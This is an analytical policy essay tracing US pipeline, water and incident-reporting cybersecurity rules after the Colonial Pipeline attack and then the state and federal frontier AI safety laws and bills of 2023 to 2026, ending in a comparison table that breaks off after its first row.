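TSA issued its first binding directive on May 27, 20 days after the ransom demand. It could act quickly because a law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lets it issue emergency security directives without first asking for public comment. A directive expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it.

TSA had therefore had the power to regulate pipelines all along, whereas the Senate's votes in 2012 had left water systems without a cybersecurity regulator. But TSA preferred not to regulate. When Obama's 2013 order prompted agencies to review their rules, TSA reported that it was encouraging companies to adopt the Framework voluntarily.

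The first directive was modest. It required owners of critical pipelines to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their weaknesses, according to The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines*. A second directive followed on July 19 and required specific technical measures. TSA sent it directly to the companies and did not publish the text.

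Companies objected strongly. Their main complaints, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), were that the measures were too prescriptive, the deadlines were too short, and the directive made no allowance for differences between facilities. The secrecy also made it harder for companies to discuss the requirements with each other. Installing security patches was harder than on office computers, because restarting a pipeline's control system may mean stopping the flow of fuel. So many operators asked for workarounds or more time that their requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team, according to SecurityWeek.

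Ridge predicted in 2012 that regulation would become too prescriptive, and TSA's second directive is the best evidence for his view. But TSA wrote it in an emergency, under a law that let it skip consultation, whereas the February bill would have made DHS start from industry's own proposals. By defeating that bill, the Chamber helped pipeline companies avoid federal cybersecurity rules for another nine years, but the companies then received the prescriptive rules the Chamber had most feared.

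TSA changed course a year later with a revised directive, announced on July 21, 2022. It described the new measures as "performance-based" and said that it had drawn on extensive advice from industry (TSA 2022). Owners now had to achieve certain results, such as separating their networks so that the pipeline could keep running safely if intruders got into the business computers. This separation would have addressed the problem that led Colonial to shut down. Owners also had to control access, detect intruders and patch software.

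This was very close to the performance requirements of the February bill, but stricter in one respect. A pipeline company has to submit a plan for TSA's approval, whereas the bill would have let owners choose their measures without prior approval. TSA also could not offer protection from punitive damages.

The directives have to be renewed regularly, which makes them an unreliable basis for long-term investment. GAO counted five directives that TSA had issued, revised and extended for pipelines and for freight and passenger railroads. In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent regulation, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), that would require certain pipeline and rail companies to run cyber risk management programs and report incidents.

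### A duty to report

Blount told Congress that Colonial had chosen to share details of the attack with the government, but another company might have kept quiet. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) as part of a large spending law. The Senate had already approved a similar text without objection. A reporting duty had been one of the few mandatory parts of the July 2012 bill, and Ridge had opposed such a duty on the Chamber's behalf.

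Under CIRCIA, as printed in the U.S. Code, a covered company must report a serious incident to CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. CISA may not require an earlier report. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours.

| | February bill | July bill | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Owners of systems that DHS designates | Owners of infrastructure in categories the Council identifies | Companies and public bodies that fit CISA's rule |
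| What they report | "Significant" incidents, undefined | Theft of essential data, defeat of an essential control, and attempts at either | Incidents that cause substantial loss, disruption or unauthorized access, and ransom payments |
| Deadline | Left to regulations | Left to the Council | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |
| If they fail to report | A civil penalty if they do not correct the failure in time | No stated penalty | A request for information, then a subpoena, then a lawsuit to enforce it |

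Congress fixed the drafting problem that worried Ridge in CIRCIA, which covers only incidents that cause harm or give an intruder access. A thousand failed guesses at Harrow Water's password would not have to be reported, so officials would receive fewer trivial reports.

Congress also made it safer for companies to report than to stay silent, and gave them much more assurance than the July bill had. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report. Regulators generally cannot act against a company on the basis of a report it made only to CISA. But if a company does not report and CISA has to subpoena the information, CISA may pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

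If an intruder wrecked Harrow's pumps on a Monday morning and its staff recognized the attack at once, the company would have until Thursday morning to report it. If it did not, CISA could ask for details, wait 72 hours and issue a subpoena. A court could punish continued refusal as contempt. These enforcement steps do not apply to state and local governments, so city-owned utilities, which supply most Americans with water, would have the same duty to report, but there would be almost no way to enforce it.

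Reports could also supply some of the evidence GAO lacked when it tried to judge the Framework. They must describe the weakness that attackers used and the defenses in place at the time, and CISA must give congressional leaders monthly totals. After several years, analysts might learn which safeguards tend to fail, though they would still know little about companies that had not suffered an attack. CIRCIA does not require any company to improve its security.

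### Why the reports have not started

Almost none of this was in force by December 2026, because the duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a few weeks late in April 2024, and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown at DHS.

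CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 organizations, about 98 percent of them small, and produce 210,525 reports through 2033, according to the trade publication CRN. The 2012 bills had aimed at a much smaller group of owners. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the proposed rule would reach every community water system serving more than 3,300 people. It would therefore cover the town of 30,000 that the February bill would have left out.

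The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* cited CISA's cost estimate of around $2.6 billion over 11 years. That would average about $750 a year for each covered organization if they paid all of it, and the government would bear part of the cost. This is a far better answer than Napolitano could give about the February bill, but the cost of reporting incidents is also easier to estimate than the cost of securing infrastructure such as pumping stations.

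Many commenters wanted CISA to cover fewer organizations, reduce the burden and align the rule with other reporting requirements. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA lets a company file one report instead of separate ones to CISA and another agency, but only after the two agencies have agreed to share what they receive.

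CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The government had not released the text, so companies did not know how far CISA had narrowed the rule. The law firm Wiley told its clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that they could still ask for meetings with White House officials about the rule's scope, deadlines and burden.

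This delay makes Baker's forecast of eight to ten years for the February bill look more realistic. CIRCIA requires only reports, yet more than four and a half years after Congress passed it, companies still did not have to file them.

### The 2023 strategy

The Biden administration wanted to require standards as well as reports. Its *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, published on March 2, 2023, credited voluntary approaches with "meaningful improvements" but concluded that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes", and that the market often put owners who invested in prevention at a disadvantage. Obama's officials had reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. Biden had been Obama's vice president, so party does not easily explain the change.

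The White House did not publish measurements to support its verdict, and GAO had shown that agencies mostly lacked them. The strategy relied on the judgment of officials who had dealt with the attack on Colonial Pipeline and other attacks, much as the Solarium Commission had relied on its members' judgment three years earlier.

The administration planned to set requirements under existing law wherever it could and to ask Congress to fill the gaps. It wanted the requirements to specify results and to build on the Framework and other familiar standards. It recognized that some sectors could not easily absorb the cost and encouraged regulators to let companies recover security spending through their rates. The Obama administration had explored the same idea. State and local officials set most of those rates, so the federal government could still only encourage them to allow it.

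Like Obama's order, the strategy could not create authority that Congress had withheld. The EPA ran into this problem almost at once.

### The attempt to inspect water systems

On March 3, 2023, the day after the strategy came out, the EPA sent the states a memorandum on cybersecurity at public water systems. The states already carried out on-site inspections called sanitary surveys, usually every three years for community systems. Federal regulations required inspectors to examine eight subjects, including a system's pumps and their controls. The EPA now interpreted those regulations as also requiring states to examine the security of the computers operating this equipment.

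The interpretation was plausible, because a state inspector already checks that Harrow's pumps work, and the public has as much interest in whether an outsider can switch them off. Under the memorandum, the state could inspect the controls itself, rely on an assessment by the utility or an outside expert, or use another state program that was at least as strict. If the state found a significant deficiency, such as a factory password on the pump controllers, it would have to make Harrow correct the problem. This would have given Harrow its first enforceable federal duty to fix a weakness in its computer security.

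Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court in St. Louis to strike the memorandum down in April. Two groups representing utilities, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case on their side. The challengers made three main arguments:

- **Procedure.** The EPA had imposed a new duty without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires.
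- **Authority.** Congress had dealt with cybersecurity at water systems in a 2018 law. That law required systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including risks to their computers, and to certify to the EPA every five years that they had done so. The challengers saw no sign that Congress had also wanted states to inspect every system's cybersecurity.
- **Practicality.** Most state inspectors were trained in engineering and public health, not computer security. Small systems would struggle to pay for repairs, and the utilities worried that survey reports might reveal their weaknesses to attackers.

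The procedural argument was the strongest. The EPA called the memorandum an interpretation of existing rules, but the states would have had to change how they inspected thousands of utilities. Public comment would also have exposed the practical problems earlier. The argument from the 2018 law is more evenly balanced, since Congress can ask utilities to assess themselves without meaning to stop others from assessing them too.

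In July the court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew it in October, so the judges never decided whether the agency had read its rules correctly. The EPA kept offering training and free assessments to utilities that wanted them.

Six weeks later, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Workers switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. CISA said the attackers had probably exploited default passwords on that type of controller, the same weakness as in the earlier Harrow example. The timing was embarrassing for the memorandum's opponents, but the attack is little evidence that the lawsuit left the station less secure. With surveys every three years, Pennsylvania might well not have inspected it before November even if the memorandum had stayed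 in force.

The EPA's inspections offer better evidence that voluntary measures were not enough. In May 2024 the agency announced that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements of the 2018 law, which called mainly for paperwork. Some had left out parts of their risk assessments or emergency plans, and inspectors also found default passwords and single logins that whole staffs shared. The inspected systems may not have been typical.

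The American Water Works Association opposed some mandates but supported a bill introduced in 2024 that would let an industry-run body write binding cybersecurity standards for water systems, subject to the EPA's approval. The 2005 statute had already created a similar arrangement for bulk electricity. The utilities wanted Congress to make the decision and wanted a large role in writing the rules, and the February 2012 bill would have given them some of both.

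Congress did not pass the water bill that year. Harrow still has to assess its risks and certify that it has an emergency plan, but if it finds that its pump controllers still use the factory password, it can note this in the assessment and leave the password unchanged. In 2014 the EPA told the White House that its existing requirements were sufficient. If it had asked for more authority then, Congress might well have refused, but the agency would not have been on record in the years since as needing none.

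### Old laws in court

In June 2024 the Supreme Court made such improvisation riskier. Under the Chevron doctrine, judges had for 40 years generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended that doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

The EPA had already withdrawn the water memorandum eight months before the ruling. The ruling would not have settled every question in that case, because the EPA had mainly interpreted its own regulations, and the Court left in place a separate, narrower doctrine for such interpretations. But if the EPA tried again, a judge would decide independently whether drinking water law allows cybersecurity inspections.

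CIRCIA is much safer from legal challenge because Congress told CISA to define which organizations and incidents the rule covers, and the Court said that judges must respect such delegations as long as an agency stays within their limits. Companies could still argue that a rule covering more than 300,000 organizations goes beyond what Congress meant by critical infrastructure. TSA's position is somewhere between the two, because Congress gave it broad power over transportation security without writing detailed cybersecurity standards for pipelines.

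Section 103(g) of the July bill relied on regulators' existing powers, and many of the laws behind those powers predated the internet. After the 2024 ruling, an agency relying on one of those laws would have had a harder time in court. A statute that explicitly mentions cybersecurity is therefore more valuable now than when the Senate failed to pass one.

### Changes since January 2025

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has kept some mandates and dropped others. The fate of two mandates depended partly on how clearly Congress had authorized them.

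In its 2014 review, the Coast Guard found no clear authority to regulate cybersecurity specifically, but in 2018 Congress added cybersecurity to the law on port security plans. In January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, the Coast Guard published cybersecurity rules for ports and American ships. The rules require security plans, training and incident reports. The new administration let them take effect in July 2025.

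The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had acted in the same week, after Chinese spies broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. In November 2025 the FCC, under a new Republican majority, revoked the ruling by two votes to one. The majority said the FCC had misread the law, and pointed to security improvements that carriers had agreed to make voluntarily. The vote followed party lines, so the commissioners' views on regulation probably mattered at least as much as the legal argument, but the weak legal basis made the ruling easy to reverse.

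The administration also weakened the voluntary side of the system. In March 2025 DHS abolished the advisory council that had let sector coordinating councils and officials meet in private. CISA, which runs most of the voluntary programs, lost about a third of its staff that year. By September 2026 it was setting up a new structure for working with industry and was close to filling hundreds of vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). Atkins and Lawson had found that partnerships depended on personal trust and on agencies with resources to offer, and both take longer to rebuild than staff numbers.

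Even the law on information sharing, the part of the 2012 agenda that nearly everyone supported, lapsed twice. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat data, expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November, but it lapsed again for a few days around the end of January 2026. Congress then extended it to the end of September. A further stopgap moved the expiry date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

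During a lapse, Harrow could still warn a neighboring utility about a stolen login, but its lawyers would have to consider the privacy and antitrust risks that had made companies hesitate before 2015. The lawyers would have to reconsider those risks every few months, as the next deadline approached.

The White House wanted a long renewal of the law, and banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend its protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The main obstacle was Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. He insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

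On December 5, 2026, the legal protections that business had wanted most in 2012 were six days from lapsing again.

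## Federal and state rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to control the catastrophic risks of their models. The existing rules came from companies' own promises, presidential orders and three states.

### The 2023 promises and the reporting order

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Nine more companies joined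 over the following year.

No agency checked whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was about 50 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. The last figure may be unfair, since companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, but outsiders had no way to tell whether a company that published little was being discreet or careless.

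Some developers wanted more than voluntary commitments at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI publicly called for the government to license powerful models in 2023.

On October 30, 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one section required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that hardly any model had reached. They had to report on the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defense.

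The order did not require any company to pass a test or delay a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He revoked the order that day, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

### Voluntary testing under Trump

Three days later, Trump told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. Government testing of models continued because it was based on agreements with companies. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

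In the days before June 4, 2026, Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House also formed a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Senator Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the cyber threats that AI poses. Their letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

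None of this amounted to support for binding rules. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature tried to set binding rules first. Its bill SB 1047, passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

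Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The objection is fair, but it supports regulating small models as well rather than leaving large ones unregulated.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and relied on disclosure. It took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these risks as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not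 punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

The company writes and publishes its own framework, but the state can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking it. A cautious company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It too would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones. The state has already opened registration.

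Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and in force from the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, the public must rely mainly on what each company reports about itself.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) points out that the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer cannot easily run different safety programs in different states, so these laws affect how companies behave nationwide. Opponents of the laws therefore turned to Congress.

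### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That November, Republican leaders tried again to block the state laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were seeking support for new language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. Congress passed the bill without it.

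In December 2025 Trump, acting without Congress, ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of these laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

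In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI.

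There is a good case for a single national rule on model development, since a model trained in one state can do harm in all fifty. But the White House was asking Congress to replace the only binding rules on catastrophic risk with a "minimally burdensome" standard.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced some state laws in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers. Those duties included reports, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, with civil penalties for violations (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3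 years*) and extended the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal year 2035 (Roll Call).

In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explained that the ban did not cover deployment, so states could still regulate chatbots and deepfakes. But it did cover the development of every model, not only frontier ones. According to ArcaMax, Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the ban would displace, along with part of another on watermarking AI content.

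Industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The draft also covered workforce training and AI literacy, but the Future of Privacy Forum thought the rules for frontier models would matter most to many developers, as it wrote in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

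### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The sponsors took much of this advice. On July 23, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, they introduced a shorter bill that covered only frontier models. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the June draft "so we could develop a better bill", according to Rep. Obernolte's office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

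| Tier | Who belongs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework the company must follow; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
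| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the government |

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, welcomed the spending test in the belief that it would catch laboratories with small revenues and huge budgets. The post also noted that the June draft had allowed 15 days for incident reports.

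Suppose a developer, Larkspur, has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI in the past three years, which puts it in the top tier. An auditor checks each year whether Larkspur follows its own framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised little and did what it promised would pass the audit but could fail the verifier's assessment. The same company would face little risk of penalties under SB 53.

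The verifier must report at least every six months. Suppose Larkspur receives a report on March 1 finding that its safeguards would not stop a terrorist from getting help with a biological weapon. The Under Secretary receives the report the same day. Larkspur has until March 15 to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By March 31, Larkspur must send the government its own account, including the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

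The bill is less clear about what happens if Larkspur refuses to fix the problem. It allows fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding records or missing a report, about 7 percent of what Larkspur spends on AI each day. But section 5 does not directly require developers to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap, because the bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action". However, that phrase could refer to the verifiers and not the developers.

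If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

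The same section would bar any official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model by any other means on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get a hearing, a judge and a deadline, none of which they can count on if a president acts without a set procedure.

The verifier has to judge Larkspur's safeguards against a weak standard, which accepts a risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) already contained this test. Suppose Larkspur's model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $25 billion in expected harm, but the standard would not require it. The disaster may also harm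 people who don't share in the benefits.

Assessment could also start late. The duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no private market for such checks exists yet. It wants the government to do the work itself at first and hand it over gradually.

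### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would preempt much less state law than the June draft. It would preempt state rules only on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and only where those rules concern catastrophic risk. The sponsors named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply their general laws to developers. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the federal reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules.

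Rep. Trahan's office said this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. But the new version's preemption has no expiry date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

The bill would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its preemption clause would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law in mid-2027, states could not enforce their own framework rules during that year, and Illinois might never carry out its first audit. Developers would probably keep their existing frameworks, but no law would require them to until the federal deadline.

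The bill may let states keep enforcing existing duties. It bars them from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to bar enforcement of existing duties too. Congress could make that clear by deleting "new", and could avoid a gap in regulation by letting each state rule stand until its federal replacement takes effect.

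### What companies and their critics want

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules than these in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants frontier laboratories to face mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

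The FRONTIER Act covers part of this list. Its verifiers would have access to a developer's staff and systems, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop training only if catastrophe were imminent. The Act has no waiting period.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but that support does not commit them to the November proposals. A company that supports regulation in general may still oppose a particular bill, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it opposed SB 1047 after calling for licensing in 2023.

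David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. That suspicion is reasonable whenever market leaders ask for regulation, but it applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose costliest duties fall only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called that bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute.

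Amodei's waiting period is harder to judge because it would slow the leading companies most but could also stop a fast-moving rival from overtaking them. The power to block training would need the closest scrutiny, because officials would use it case by case and companies would lobby over every decision.

The Chamber has not rejected AI regulation outright. In 2023 a commission it set up called for a risk-based regulatory framework that would rely on existing laws and fill their gaps. But the Chamber's priority has been a single national standard, and in 2025 it supported the moratorium on state laws even though Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

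Some safety advocates think even the bipartisan bills are too weak. One group told Roll Call in June that the Great American AI Act did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

### The Senate and the next Congress

A tougher Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came earlier, in the autumn of 2025. Its sponsors were Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, who had belonged to the Kyl-Whitehouse group in 2012. The bill would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That requirement is much closer to a license than anything in the FRONTIER Act. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on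 their AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

By then Congress had dozens of AI bills across its two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Separate bipartisan talks, centered on the Senate Commerce Committee, looked like the best chance of action that year, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators were divided over how far to go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the group could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

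Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own plan eight days later. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for legislation and executive action. According to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026), they include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasized the federal government's role in testing. Cantwell's principles are not yet a bill, so they leave open the question that had divided the negotiators.

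House committees moved faster, approving 11 AI bills over the summer, but none of those had reached a floor vote by September 17 either, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a September committee vote on the bill. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing models, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported. In early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced.

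| Proposal | Main idea | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory federal testing before release | Introduced in the Senate; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal duties in exchange for a three-year ban on state development rules | Discussion draft; its sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders; narrow, permanent preemption | Introduced in the House and referred to two committees |
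| Senate Commerce talks | Bipartisan safety bill | Stalled in late September without a bill |
| Cantwell's framework | Mandatory standards and continuous testing | Six principles, published in October |

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the old Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A bill will still need 60 votes to end Senate debate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

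## Where the comparison between 2012 and AI holds and fails

Writers on AI have borrowed from cybersecurity policy since at least July 2023. That month, a Washington research institute told the White House that cyber risk management was a useful guide for regulating frontier models, as Mitchell reported in *National security group points to cyber risk management as model* (2023). A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adapted three kinds of cybersecurity framework for AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *What AI policy can learn from cyber* argues that security mandates encouraged innovation, though one of its main examples is a law that binds federal agencies, not private companies.

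Experts have been setting security standards and testing systems against them since the 1960s. Stewart Baker, who testified for the February bill, calls the result "at best a partial success" in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. RAND, a research organization, concludes in an overview that no earlier technology is a perfect guide to governing AI.

These writers draw mainly on frameworks, testing and audits, not on the Senate votes of 2012, so the verdicts in this table are new analysis. Published research is still relevant to most of them.

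| Feature | Bills of 2012 | AI laws and bills | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Owners of systems whose failure could be catastrophic | Developers above a level of computing power, revenue or spending | No |
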